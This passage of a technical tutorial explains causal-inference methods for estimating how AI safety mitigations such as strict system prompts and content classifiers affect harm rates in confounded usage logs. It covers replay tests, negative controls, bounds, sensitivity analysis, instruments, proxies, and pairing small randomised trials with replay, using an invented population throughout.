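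4. Average these differences within each setting, and again within groups defined by anything logged before the call, such as the operator or the account's history.

All the averages should be close to zero. In the earlier case, refusal rates depend on the type of account. Suppose memory notes cause this dependence. The logged refusal rates are 72% with the prompt on and 14% with it off. If replay without the notes gives 60% and 20%, the mismatches are 12 and 6 points. With 1,000 calls per setting, the standard error is at most about 1.6 points, so both mismatches would be obvious.

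If notes raise refusals for some users and lower them for others, their effects could cancel out in the average. The provider can check for this by comparing differences from separate conversations of the same account. These would be uncorrelated if chance alone produced them, but a persistent unlogged note would usually make them correlated.

The logs contain only one reply to each request, which makes it harder to compare full texts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank test that compares one completion from the service under test with typically 100 from a reference model. The provider could similarly rank each logged reply among 100 replays of the same request, by length or a hedging score. If nothing is missing from the log, every rank is equally likely.

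A mismatch can have causes other than confounding. The log may record the wrong setting, or the software serving the model may have changed. Even with identical inputs, a model's output can depend on which other requests the server processes in the same batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models produced a different distribution of text from Meta's published weights. With about ten completions per prompt, their test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as lower numerical precision.

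The provider can separate these causes by sending requests through the live product from test accounts with no history, then replaying them. If the test accounts' calls match their replays but real users' calls do not, the likely cause is an unlogged input about users. That input confounds M and Y only if it is also related to harm.

Replay's most important limitation is that it cannot detect a direct effect of T on Y, because replay involves no users. In the earlier case where the prompt also deters harm directly, the replayed refusal rates would match the log perfectly. Replay also fails to detect labelling errors, since the same software mislabels the logged and replayed texts alike. If the replay uses the full request but the analysis adjusts only for a topic label, a match doesn't rule out confounding through the request's wording.

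### Negative controls and placebo dates

A negative-control outcome is one that the mitigation cannot affect but that has the same suspected hidden causes as harm. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes the general idea as looking for an association that should be absent if the study's assumptions hold.

Payment fraud could serve this purpose in a usage log, since a safety prompt has no obvious way to affect whether a customer pays with a stolen card. Suppose fraud occurs on 6% of risky accounts and 1% of others. If the fraud rate is then 5% among accounts with the prompt on and 2% among the rest, a plain comparison gives a spurious 3-point effect. Adjusting for the industry label that is right 80% of the time reduces the gap only to 2.2 points, a sign that most of the confounding remains.

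The front-door formula allows for hidden confounding of T and Y, so it should estimate zero effect on fraud, and in the original invented population it does. If refusal rates depend on the type of account, the formula gives an increase of 0.85 points, which reveals that the mediator is confounded. Some methods also use variables like fraud as proxies to correct the estimate.

A placebo date test analyzes the data as if the mitigation had begun earlier than it did. If operators chose their prompts on 1 July, an analysis of June should show no effect. But the June harm rate would be 30.6% among accounts whose operators later adopted the prompt and 14.4% among the others, so a plain comparison fails the test. For the front-door graph, the analyst should compare June refusal rates, which are 20% in both groups if the graph holds, but 26% and 14% if the model treats risky accounts differently.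 The test can't detect other changes made on 1 July, such as a new suspension policy.

Neither method, as described so far, would detect a direct effect of the prompt on harm. One way to look for such an effect is to study people whom the treatment cannot reach by its usual route. *The Emergency-Care Consequences of Disrupted Prevention* (2025) does this for breast screening by examining women aged 70 and over, whom the factor that shifted screening could not affect through screening. The test statistic was 0.68, below the value of about 4.3 needed for rejection at the 5% level. With a threshold that high, the test could miss a sizeable direct effect.

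In usage logs, the analogous group is accounts for which replay shows that the model responds to every request in the same way with the prompt on or off. If harm among these accounts changes when an operator switches the prompt on, the prompt may have a direct effect, or something else may have changed the same day.

### Why passing a test is weak evidence

The anchor test can fail to detect violations large enough to matter. The table gives the weighted harm rate after a compliant answer. This rate should be the same whether or not the sign-up page preselected the prompt.

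| What is true | Preselected | Not preselected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front-door graph | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Refusal rates also depend on U | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| The prompt also deters harm directly by 2 points | 23.8% | 24.2% |

Preselection changes the share of accounts with the prompt on by only 20 percentage points, so a direct effect of 2 percentage points produces a gap of 0.4 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an analyst needs roughly 300,000 independent accounts, even when also using the refused requests. With the front-door formula, the analyst needs only about 400 for the same chance of detecting the 5-point effect itself. A dataset large enough to estimate an effect can therefore be far too small to test the graph.

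*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) makes the general point that failing to reject a hypothesis of little confounding is not evidence for it. The remedy is an equivalence test, where the null hypothesis is that the violation is too large and the analyst tries to reject it. To rule out direct effects above 2 points in this example, the analyst would need the gap's confidence interval to lie entirely between −0.4 and 0.4 points.

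Even unlimited data cannot distinguish graphs that imply the same constraints. This is less of a problem for the anchor test, because Bhattacharya and Nabi list every four-variable graph that meets their conditions and implies the constraint, and the same formula gives the effect in all of them. But their result relies on faithfulness, which rules out effects that cancel exactly. If preselection itself raised harm by 0.4 points and the prompt directly lowered it by 2, both averages after a compliant answer would be 24.2%, and the graph would pass the test despite being wrong in two places.

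Trying several graphs and keeping one that passes raises the chance of accepting a wrong graph. If an analyst tests five wrong graphs, and each test independently has an 80% chance of rejecting its graph, the chance that at least one passes is 67%. The usual confidence interval also doesn't account for the analyst having used the same data to choose the graph. Choosing the graph and its tests in advance avoids this problem. Otherwise, the analyst can test graphs on some operators' accounts and estimate the effect using the rest, though this leaves a smaller sample for each step.

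Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling (2026), in *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty*, propose averaging the estimates from several graphs instead, giving more weight to graphs whose constraints come closer to holding. The method needs at least one graph that is both correct and testable, and they warn that near-violations of faithfulness can be fairly common and may leave a large bias. In their analysis of Framingham data on high blood glucose and heart disease, back-door adjustment gave an increase in risk of 8.6 points (95% interval 4.8 to 11.5), while the front-door formula gave 1.1 points (0.6 to 1.6). The tests hardly distinguished the two, giving them weights of 0.45 and 0.55, and the combined estimate of 4.4 points fell outside both intervals.

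## What to do when the effect is not identified

When the graph fails the identification procedure, or a test casts serious doubt on the graph, the analyst can still report the range of effects consistent with the logs, or narrow that range with further assumptions. The four main options, from weakest assumptions to strongest, are bounds that hold under any amount of confounding, assumed limits on the strength of the confounding, instruments (outside events that change who gets the mitigation), and proxies (imperfect measurements of the hidden factor).

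These examples use the same invented population, where the strict prompt actually reduces harm by 5 points but the raw comparison shows a 9.4-point increase. The analyst now has only T and Y, perhaps because a hidden factor confounds the mediator.

### Bounds without assumptions

Half the accounts had the prompt on, and 23.8% of those ended in harm. Nobody knows what would have happened to the other half with the prompt on, but their harm rate must lie between 0 and 1. E[Y(1)] is therefore at least 0.5 × 0.238 = 0.119 and at most 0.119 + 0.5 = 0.619. For any setting t and an outcome of 0 or 1,

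P(T = t) E[Y | T = t] ≤ E[Y(t)] ≤ P(T = t) E[Y | T = t] + P(T ≠ t).

The same calculation puts E[Y(0)] between 0.072 and 0.572, so the effect lies between 0.119 − 0.572 = −0.453 and 0.619 − 0.072 = 0.547. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990.

The main weakness of this interval is that it always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so it cannot show whether a mitigation helps or harms. A larger log does not narrow it, and neither does conditioning on the logged context X, because the interval within each value of X also has a width of 1.

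The bounds are more useful for a mitigation that almost every account already has. Suppose 99% of accounts have the prompt on and 1% of those end in harm. If every account had it, the harm rate would be between 0.99% and 1.99%. That range is enough for a provider that only needs to know whether harm would stay below 3%, although the prompt's effect remains unknown.

Knowing how a mitigation works can narrow the interval, as knowing the share of messages a filter flags did earlier. Assuming that the prompt never causes harm would also narrow the interval, to between −0.453 and 0, but this assumes the sign of the effect, which is usually what the analyst wants to find out.

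### Limiting how strong the confounding can be

The no-assumption bounds allow for absurd cases, such as one in which every account without the prompt would cause harm if given it. A sensitivity analysis excludes such cases by assuming a limit on the strength of the hidden confounding, then shows how the conclusion changes under looser limits.

A popular version is the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, define it by the condition that, for all values of X and U,

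1/Λ ≤ odds(T = 1 | X, U) ÷ odds(T = 1 | X) ≤ Λ.

The odds are the probability of having the mitigation divided by the probability of not having it. Learning the hidden factors could change these odds by at most a factor of Λ. When Λ = 1, X already accounts for all the confounding. In the invented population, the overall odds are 1. The odds are 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 for risky accounts and 1/4 for other accounts, so the true value of Λ is 4.

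By Bayes' rule, a limit on the odds also limits the unseen harm rates. Let μ be the harm rate among accounts with the prompt on. If the accounts without it had also had it on, their harm rate could be at most Λμ, and their rate of avoiding harm at least (1 − μ) ÷ Λ. Their harm rate therefore lies between

- the larger of μ ÷ Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − μ), and
- the smaller of Λμ and 1 − (1 − μ) ÷ Λ.

The analyst uses these two values in place of 0 and 1 in the earlier calculation. With Λ = 4, the unseen harm rate lies between 0.06 and 0.81, so E[Y(1)] lies between 0.149 and 0.524. E[Y(0)] lies between 0.09 and 0.36. The table gives the resulting effects in percentage points.

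| Λ | Lowest effect | Highest effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +9.4 | +9.4 |
| 1.5 | +1.8 | +17.8 |
| 2 | −3.8 | +24.9 |
| 4 | −21.1 | +43.4 |
| 10 | −39.8 | +50.2 |
| No limit | −45.3 | +54.7 |

The apparent harm is compatible with no effect once Λ reaches about 1.65. A hidden factor of that strength would raise an account's chance of having the prompt only from 50% to 62%, so an analyst who knows that operators choose prompts with their customers in mind should not conclude that the prompt is harmful. The interval includes the true effect once Λ reaches about 2.1.

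Dorn and colleagues also show how to estimate these bounds when X is rich enough to need fitted models. For yes-or-no outcomes, their estimator needs only the usual treatment and outcome models. If the outcome model is right, it converges to the narrowest bounds that Λ allows. If only the treatment model is right, the bounds are still valid but may be too wide. They applied the method to 5,735 critically ill patients, some of whom had received a catheter in the right side of the heart. The doubly robust estimate was that the procedure lowered 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.0 to 7.8). A Λ of 1.23 was enough to make this estimate compatible with no effect, or 1.12 after allowing for sampling noise.

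The method's weakness is that Λ cannot be estimated from the logs. Analysts often judge which values are plausible by how much a logged variable changes the odds that the prompt is on. With the industry label that is right 80% of the time, 68% of accounts labelled risky have the prompt on, so the label changes the odds by a factor of about 2.1. After adjusting for the label, the estimate is +5.6 points, and a Λ of 1.33 would explain it away. A remaining hidden factor as strong as the label could therefore overturn the result.

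However, the comparison gives no upper limit. Adjusting for the label removes some of the confounding but raises the true Λ from 4 to 8.5, because Λ depends on the most extreme accounts. Here, those are ordinary accounts mislabelled as risky, which have odds of 0.25 in a group whose odds are 2.1.

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) relaxes this requirement by letting a chosen share of units exceed the limit. This suits logs where a few operators always use a strict prompt. *A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) instead limits the share of the population in which any confounding can occur. A share of zero gives the ordinary estimate, and a share of one gives the no-assumption bounds.

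In the invented population, 5.5% of all accounts are enough to explain the prompt's apparent harm. Suppose these accounts would cause harm with or without the prompt, and all of them have it on. The harm rate among the remaining accounts is then 14.4% whether the prompt is on or off, so the prompt might have no effect on anyone.

### Limiting average strength

Other sensitivity analyses start from the formula for omitted-variable bias, the error that results from leaving a confounder out of a regression. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, describe software for a version that Cinelli and Hazlett published in 2020. In a linear regression, the size of the bias is

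√{ R²_Y × R²_T ÷ (1 − R²_T) } × SD(Y) ÷ SD(T).

The hidden factor explains a share R²_T of the variation in the mitigation that X leaves unexplained, and a share R²_Y of the variation in the outcome that T and X leave unexplained. The standard deviations are those of this unexplained variation.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extend the formula to flexible models. The bias is at most |ρ| × C_Y × C_T × S, where, for the average effect of a yes-or-no mitigation,

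- C_Y² is R²_Y
- C_T² = E[1 ÷ Var(T | X, U)] ÷ E[1 ÷ Var(T | X)] − 1
- S² is the outcome model's mean squared error multiplied by E[1 ÷ Var(T | X)]
- ρ is the correlation between the errors that omitting U causes in the outcome model and in the treatment weights.

The analyst can estimate S from the logs but has to judge C_Y², C_T² and |ρ|. In the invented population, the true values are C_Y² = 0.061 and C_T² = 0.5625, and S is 0.78. With |ρ| at its maximum of 1, the bias is at most 14.5 points, so the effect lies between −5.1 and +23.9 points.

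This interval is much narrower than the one from the marginal sensitivity model at the true Λ of 4, mainly because the analyst also assumed a limit on how well U predicts harm. Without that limit, the bias could reach 58.5 points, and the interval would be wider than the no-assumption bounds.

Chernozhukov and colleagues argue that limiting Λ is a stronger assumption than necessary, because the bias depends on averages. For example, adjusting for the industry label raises Λ from 4 to 8.5 but lowers C_T² from 0.5625 to 0.36. They also derive the largest C_T² that a given Λ permits, which gives an analyst with a view about Λ a rough guide to C_T².

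The analyst can summarize the result with the robustness value, which is the smallest strength a hidden factor would need on both the treatment side and the outcome side to reduce the estimate to zero. In the invented population it is 11.3%, ignoring sampling noise, so a factor weaker than that on both sides could not explain all of the apparent harm. The actual U is above this value on the treatment side, at 36%, and below it on the outcome side, at 6.1%. The robustness value alone therefore can't show whether U explains the harm, and the analyst has to put both numbers into the formula.

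To benchmark these numbers, the analyst leaves out one logged covariate at a time and measures how much it explained. In a linear model, if a covariate explains R² of the variation in the mitigation, a hidden factor k times as strong would explain k × R² ÷ (1 − R²) of the remaining variation. The industry label explains 13.0% of the variation in prompt use, so an equally strong hidden factor would explain 14.9% of the remaining variation. Cinelli and colleagues warn that using the unadjusted figure, here 13.0%, can seriously understate the bias.

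The hidden factor U explains 26.5% of the remainder, so it would have been a mistake to assume that it was no stronger than the label. More generally, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that benchmarks limit the strength of the actual hidden factor only if the analyst makes a strong assumption that it resembles the logged ones.

Benchmarking is more persuasive when the analyst can explain why one logged variable should matter most. Chernozhukov and colleagues studied whether eligibility for an American workplace pension plan increases household savings, and their linear estimate was about $9,000. Unrecorded features of employers could overturn this estimate if they were as strong as income, but not if they were a quarter as strong. People choose jobs largely for the pay, which is a reason to expect income to matter more than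 those features. For an operator's choice of safety prompt, the most important variable may be what the operator privately knows about its customers, and there is no obvious reason to think any logged variable is stronger.

None of the covariates in the savings data had a |ρ| above one half, so Chernozhukov and colleagues also reported results with |ρ| set to one half. In the invented population, that setting would give an interval from +2.1 to +16.7 points, which excludes both zero and the true effect. The actual |ρ| there is 0.99, because a single hidden factor drives both the choice of prompt and the harm.

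Recent work extends these methods to other kinds of data. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) provides robustness values and benchmarks for the time until an event, such as an account's suspension. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) covers exposures that vary continuously, such as a numerical classifier threshold. It leaves exposures with a few ordered levels, such as the settings of many content filters, to future work.

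### Instruments from defaults, rollouts and outages

An instrument Z changes who gets the mitigation but has no other connection to the outcome. A preselected prompt on a sign-up page is a good candidate. In the earlier example, the page preselected the strict prompt for a random half of operators, which raised its use from 40% to 60% of accounts. The harm rate was 18.6% with preselection and 19.6% without it. The standard formula divides one difference by the other:

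{ E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] } ÷ { P(T = 1 | Z = 1) − P(T = 1 | Z = 0) }.

This gives −0.010 ÷ 0.20 = −0.05, the true effect. The analyst needs no data on U because risky accounts were preselected at the same rate as other accounts.

The result depends on four conditions:

- Relevance: the instrument changes how often units have the mitigation, which the analyst can check.
- Exchangeability: the instrument is as good as random, perhaps after adjusting for X.
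- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the mitigation.
- Monotonicity: the instrument never makes anyone less likely to have the mitigation.

Under these conditions, the sign-up page divides the accounts into three groups. Whichever page their operator saw, 40% would have the prompt on and 40% would have it off. The other 20% would have it on only if the page preselected it. By the exclusion condition, the page makes no difference to harm in the first two groups. The whole 1-point difference in harm therefore comes from the 20% whose setting depends on the page, and dividing that difference by 0.20 gives the average effect among those accounts, which are usually called compliers.

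Half the compliers in this example are risky, as in the whole population, so the average effect on them equals the average effect overall. The formula would give −8 points if preselection had changed the setting only on risky accounts, and −2 if it had done so only on other accounts. The instrument cannot be used to estimate the effect on accounts whose operators would never switch on the prompt, although a provider considering making it compulsory would need to know that effect.

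Monotonicity fails if some operators dislike being steered and react against the default. Suppose preselecting the prompt lowers its use by 10 points among risky accounts but raises it by 30 points among the others. The formula then gives a 1-point increase in harm, even though the prompt reduces harm on every kind of account.

Small violations of exclusion can also bias the estimate substantially. If the page with preselection also contained safety advice that directly cut harm by half a point, the estimate would be −7.5 points instead of −5, because the formula divides the half point by 0.20. Dividing by 0.20 also makes the estimate noisy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point difference in harm, the analyst needs about 24,000 independent accounts for each version of the page. If the provider had randomised the prompt itself, 1,000 accounts in each arm would have been enough.

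Many past product changes look like instruments, but each needs checking. Turning Gemini's filters off by default probably changed how many developers used a filter, but the change came with a new model, which can affect harm directly. A default that changes only for new customers, with the model unchanged, would be a better instrument.

Staggered rollouts give some users a mitigation before others. Anthropic released its retrained biology classifier this way, but customers on other companies' clouds differ from users of Anthropic's own apps, so early access was not effectively random. An analyst could instead compare how the harm rate changed in each group. If it fell from 5.0% to 4.2% among users who had the classifier and from 3.0% to 2.8% among those who did not yet have it, the estimated effect would be −0.6 percentage points. This estimate assumes that the two rates would have changed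 by the same amount without the classifier. Randomizing the rollout order would remove the need for that assumption.

Outages can serve as instruments, like the filter timeouts discussed earlier. But an outage may also slow down the whole product or cause users to resend their messages, which violates the exclusion restriction. Even an outage without these side effects is informative only about the mitigation's effect on the kinds of messages people send at those hours.

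An analyst who doubts monotonicity can still use an instrument to narrow the bounds on the effect in the whole population. E[Y(1)] must be the same under both versions of the page, so it must lie within the no-assumption bounds for each. Applying this to both potential outcomes narrows the interval for the effect from [−0.453, 0.547] to [−0.358, 0.442], which still includes zero.

Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2026), in *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model*, get narrower bounds by combining an instrument with a limit on Λ. In their constructed example, the instrument alone puts the effect between −0.118 and 0.482. Limiting Λ to 1.6 within each group defined by the instrument gives −0.047 to 0.321. Using both gives 0.131 to 0.293, which excludes zero without assuming monotonicity or changing the population.

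The combination also shows when Λ is too small. In their example, no possible world fits both the data and the instrument's assumptions if Λ is below 1.375, so the logs show that some confounding exists. In the invented population, the sign-up page rules out values below about 1.27, but the true Λ is well above this lower limit.

### Changes that affect some users more than others

Sometimes a provider updates its model for everyone on the same day, which leaves no group without the update. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, proposes a method for such cases, developed at Google. A new version may improve coding much more than creative writing, so programmers experience a larger improvement than novelists using the same model. The method computes the quality each user experiences as

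Q = Σ (user's share of work in category c) × (version's quality score in category c).

The shares are fixed at their values from before the update, so they cannot reflect users moving towards tasks the model has become better at. The analyst subtracts the average Q for each version and compares users of the same version. This removes anything that affects all users of a version equally, such as a marketing campaign.

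Tribbia tested the method on synthetic data covering 100,000 users, three versions and 26 weeks, fitting the main model to a sample of 2,000 users. The true effect of quality on active days was 1.0 on the log-odds scale. The method recovered 81% to 88% of this effect, while a regression that ignored versions recovered 63% and one that used current task shares recovered 62%.

Tribbia attributes the shortfall to noise in the measured shares. Dividing the estimated effect by the shares' estimated reliability, 0.861, gave a corrected effect of 1.017 (95% interval 0.915 to 1.109). The same correction made the estimates for the other two outcomes worse. The estimate for session duration went from 0.396 to 0.459, when the true effect was 0.4, and the estimate for the chance of leaving the service went from −0.82 to −0.95, when the true effect was −0.6. With real data, the analyst would not know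 the true effects, so could not tell from the results whether to apply the correction.

The method assumes that no hidden factor influences both a user's mix of tasks and how their engagement changes over time. The synthetic data satisfy this assumption, so testing on them checks the estimator but not whether the assumption holds for real users. One of the falsification tests, which uses the next version's quality scores, was uninformative because those scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the current ones.

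A provider could adapt the method to a mitigation that changes more for some topics than for others. Suppose a retrained classifier now blocks 3% of biology questions instead of 20% and treats other topics as before. The share of messages blocked falls by 8.5 percentage points for a user who asks about biology half the time and by 1.7 points for a user who asks about it a tenth of the time. The analyst could then check whether harm changes more for the first user.

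The assumption is harder to defend for safety outcomes than for engagement. Users who ask mostly about biology or hacking may differ in what they intend to do, and news events may change those intentions in the same month as the update. The comparison also misses any effect that is the same for all users, because it removes each version's average.

### Proxies for the hidden factor

Proximal causal inference uses measurements that are related to U but too inaccurate for ordinary adjustment. *An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (2020) presents the framework, and Cui, Pu and colleagues (2020), in *Semiparametric proximal causal inference*, develop a doubly robust version. It requires two kinds of proxy:

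- A treatment proxy, Z, can influence T or share causes with it, but is unrelated to Y once U, X and T are known.
- An outcome proxy, W, can influence Y or share causes with it, but is unrelated to T and Z once U and X are known.

A valid instrument also qualifies as a treatment proxy. In the invented population, the industry label can serve as Z and payment fraud, the earlier negative-control outcome, as W. Fraud occurs on 6% of risky accounts and 1% of others, whatever the prompt. The logs contain these rates:

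| Prompt | Label | Harm | Fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On | Risky | 26.8% | 5.7% |
| On | Other | 17.5% | 3.5% |
| Off | Risky | 22.5% | 3.5% |
| Off | Other | 10.6% | 1.3% |

The two middle rows have the same fraud rate, 3.5%. Fraud depends only on the type of account, so these groups must contain the same proportion of risky accounts, and the difference between their harm rates is the true effect of −5 points. The fraud rate across all accounts is also 3.5%, so the two harm rates equal E[Y(1)] and E[Y(0)].

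Few logs will contain such a convenient match, so the general method uses an outcome bridge function, h. This is a function of W whose average follows the harm rate as Z varies:

E[Y | Z, T, X] = E[h(W, T, X) | Z, T, X].

With the prompt on, harm rises by 4.2 points for each extra point of fraud, so h is 0.028 for accounts without fraud and 4.228 for accounts with it. The average of h over all accounts is 0.028 + 4.2 × 0.035 = 0.175, which is E[Y(1)], even though the individual values are not probabilities.

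A treatment bridge function, q, plays the part of the weights in inverse-probability weighting. It is a function of Z that satisfies

E[q(Z, t, X) | W, T = t, X] = 1 ÷ P(T = t | W, X).

The doubly robust estimate is the average over all records of

h(W, 1, X) − h(W, 0, X) ± q(Z, T, X) × { Y − h(W, T, X) },

with a plus sign if the mitigation was on and a minus sign if it was off. Cui and colleagues prove that it is consistent if the model for either bridge function is right, provided that the proxies meet their conditions. If W and X capture all the confounding and W also serves as Z, it reduces to the augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimator described earlier.

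Double robustness does not help if a proxy is invalid. Suppose operators who choose the strict prompt also check payments more carefully, which halves fraud on their accounts. The outcome proxy then depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the type of account, and the method gives an estimated increase in harm of 6.0 points.

Another condition, completeness, requires the proxies to vary enough to distinguish all the relevant values of U. For categorical variables, Cui and colleagues explain that Z must have at least as many categories as U. Suppose half the risky accounts are malicious and the other half careless, and neither the label nor fraud distinguishes them:

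| Account | Share of accounts | Prompt on | Harm with prompt | Harm without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 25% | 95% | 40% | 50% |
| Careless | 25% | 65% | 16% | 22% |
| Other | 50% | 20% | 7% | 9% |

The true average effect is still −5 points, but the raw comparison gives +13.3 and the proximal method gives +1.4. The proxies remove most of the confounding, but the estimate still has the wrong sign because operators see a difference between malicious and careless customers that the proxies don't measure.

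A numerical summary of past conversations can contain hundreds of variables and still not satisfy completeness, which depends on how those variables vary with U. If they mostly describe topic and writing style, they may fail to separate a malicious user from a curious one. The analyst also does not know how many relevant differences U contains. Completeness involves a variable nobody has observed, and Cui and colleagues note that it may not be directly testable. Distributions that violate it can come arbitrarily close to ones that satisfy it.

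The conditions on Z and W are also hard to meet with past conversations. A message that revealed a user's intentions may have led the operator to choose the strict prompt, which would disqualify it as an outcome proxy. It may also have given the user information that contributes to later harm, which would disqualify it as a treatment proxy. Fraud records and industry labels are more limited, but it is easier to establish what influenced them.

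Even valid proxies can give noisy results. In a log of 10,000 accounts, the 2.2-point gap in fraud between the first two rows of the table has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the bridge function divides by that gap. More generally, the equations that define bridge functions are often ill-posed, meaning small errors in the data can cause large errors in the solution. Cui and colleagues therefore recommend simple models for h and q. *Minimax Kernel Machine Learning for a Class of Doubly Robust Functionals* (2021) uses flexible machine learning instead.

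Newer proximal methods can estimate more kinds of effects. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) covers interventions that shift each unit's existing exposure, such as making every operator's filter slightly stricter. In its simulations, bridge functions were hard to estimate when the proxies were weakly related to U, but less so with larger samples. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) estimates effects along particular causal paths, which could help to separate a prompt's effect through refusals from its other effects. Its estimator is consistent if any one of four sets of models is correct, but it requires proxies that can support all six of its bridge functions.

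### A rule for choosing

The analyst should first write down how large an effect would change the decision. For example, a provider might keep the strict prompt unless it raises harm by more than 2 points. The analyst then tries the routes in the order given here and stops once the whole interval for the effect, including sampling noise, lies on one side of that threshold.

Each further step needs evidence from outside the outcome data. For a sensitivity analysis, interviews with operators about how they choose prompts could help set Λ. For an instrument, a release record could show that nothing else changed on the same day. For proxies, the people who run the systems that record them should describe everything that influences each one. If nobody can provide this evidence, the analyst should report the wider interval.

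The best method also depends on the decision. A provider deciding whether to preselect the prompt needs the effect on accounts whose setting this would change, and an instrument based on preselection measures that effect. A provider deciding whether to impose the prompt on everyone needs the average effect, so it should prefer instrument-based bounds for the whole population, or proxies if it can defend them. If the interval still includes both acceptable and unacceptable effects, the provider needs new data, preferably from randomising the mitigation for some accounts.

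## Adding a small randomised experiment to the logs

Randomising a mitigation removes confounding because a random draw does not depend on who an operator's customers are. In the invented population, a trial with 1,000 accounts in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the strict prompt's 5-point effect. Real trials often have to be small because they disrupt the product or leave some people without a safeguard. Statisticians have therefore looked for ways to combine a small trial with a large confounded log. Jin and Syrgkanis apply this idea to language models, where replay provides a third source of data.

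### A log, an experiment and replay

In the study, the treatment T is the choice of model, not a mitigation. M is the model's output, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. The graph is the same as the one for the invented population, except for the logged context X. Users choose the model in the log, but the experiment assigns it at random. Replay can run any model on a stored request, but it produces outputs without user reactions.

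Jin and Syrgkanis make five assumptions:

1. In the experiment, the assignment of models is independent of U, both overall and within each context X.
2. Replay produces each output as often as the live model would, and every output it can produce could also occur in the experiment.
3. The log and the experiment measure the same outcome, and Y depends on X, M and U in the same way in both and under an intervention.
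4. Given X and T, the output is independent of U. This limits the method to single replies from systems that keep no memory of the user.
5. The experiment's contexts come from the population whose average the analyst wants.

Under these assumptions, the experiment and replay together identify the effect:

E[Y(t) | X = x] = Σₘ P(M = m | T = t, X = x) × r(x, m).

The log does not appear in the formula. The probabilities come from replay, and r(x, m) is the mean outcome in the experiment after output m in context x.

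The proof starts from randomisation, which makes T independent of U within each context. Assumption 4 extends this independence to the outputs, so users who received different outputs to the same request do not differ systematically in U, and r(x, m) measures the effect of the output itself. Assumption 3 lets the analyst apply r to a world where everyone has model t. Replay shows how often each output would occur in that world, and assumption 5 justifies averaging the results over the experiment's contexts.

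The formula works equally well for a strict prompt that meets the assumptions. In the invented population, it gives the same result as the front-door formula, but it takes the harm rates after each kind of reply from the trial and the refusal rates from replay.

Replay also makes a smaller trial possible. Comparing the arms directly requires 2,000 accounts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in harm. If replay supplies the refusal rates, the trial has to measure only the 12.5-point difference between refused and answered requests, which requires about 300 accounts for the same chance of detection.

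This saving depends on the graph being correct. In the earlier example where refusal rates depend on the hidden type of account, the true effect is −5.75 points. In a trial that randomised the prompt for half the accounts, the formula would give −2.4 points, even if replay gave the right average refusal rates. If the prompt also deterred harm directly by 2 points, the formula would give −5.3 instead of −7. Comparing the arms directly gives the right answer in both cases, because it needs no assumption about how the prompt works.

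An analyst should therefore report the plain comparison as well. A clear disagreement between the two estimates is evidence against the graph, but a small trial can easily miss it. With 2,000 accounts, the chance of detecting the gap between −2.4 and −5.75 is only about 50%.

### Whether identification requires randomisation

Jin and Syrgkanis write that without randomisation, "identification is impossible regardless of OBS size", where OBS is the log. This claim is too general for their graph, which is the front-door graph with logged context. They do not mention the front-door formula, so the following derivation is new.

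Take the logged users with context x who chose model t′ and received output m. By assumption 4, the output reveals nothing more about U, so their mean outcome is

E[Y | t′, m, x] = Σᵤ P(u | t′, x) E[Y | x, m, u].

Averaging this over the models that users actually chose gives

Σₜ′ P(t′ | x) E[Y | t′, m, x] = Σᵤ P(u | x) E[Y | x, m, u].

If the log and the experiment contain the same mix of users in each context, the right-hand side is r(x, m), the quantity that Jin and Syrgkanis take from the experiment. The log alone is then enough to obtain r.

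In the log, the mean outcome after output m generally differs from r(x, m), but averaging over T, as in the earlier front-door calculation, removes the difference.

The derivation needs overlap, meaning that each output must occur under every model that users with that context choose. Twenty summarisation systems will almost never write the same summary, so for full texts the statement is close to true in practice. The statement is much less convincing for a mitigation that changes how often one model refuses, since refusals and compliant answers can both occur with the mitigation on or off. The experiment is still useful there because it allows the plain comparison of arms, which remains valid if the graph is wrong.

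### Six ways of using the log

Once the experiment and replay identify the effect, the log can still reduce noise. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six ways of estimating r:

| Method | Contribution of the log | Contribution of the experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment only | None | All the outcomes |
| Log only | All the outcomes | None |
| Representation | A short numerical summary of each request and output | Outcomes, which the analyst regresses on the summary |
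| Grounded correction | A first prediction and the summary | A correction to the prediction |
| Pooling | Outcomes with weight λ | Outcomes with weight 1 − λ, and the choice of λ |
| Residual pooling | A first prediction, and outcomes for modelling its errors | Further outcomes for modelling the errors, and the choice of weight |

Pooling minimises a weighted sum of the prediction errors in the two datasets. To choose the weight λ, the analyst leaves some models out of the experimental data, fits r with several values of λ, and keeps the value whose fit best predicts the average scores of the omitted models.

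Pooling the log with the trial helps more when the estimate from the log is less biased. In the example with a true effect of −5.75 points, the front-door estimate from the log is off by about 2.2 points, and a trial of 2,000 accounts has a standard error of 1.7. The best average of the two gives the front-door estimate a weight of about 40% and reduces the typical error to 1.4 points. The raw comparison from the log is off by 12 points, so its best weight is only 2%. The best weight depends on the bias of the log estimate, which the analyst has to estimate from the same small trial.

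### Results on summarisation and coding

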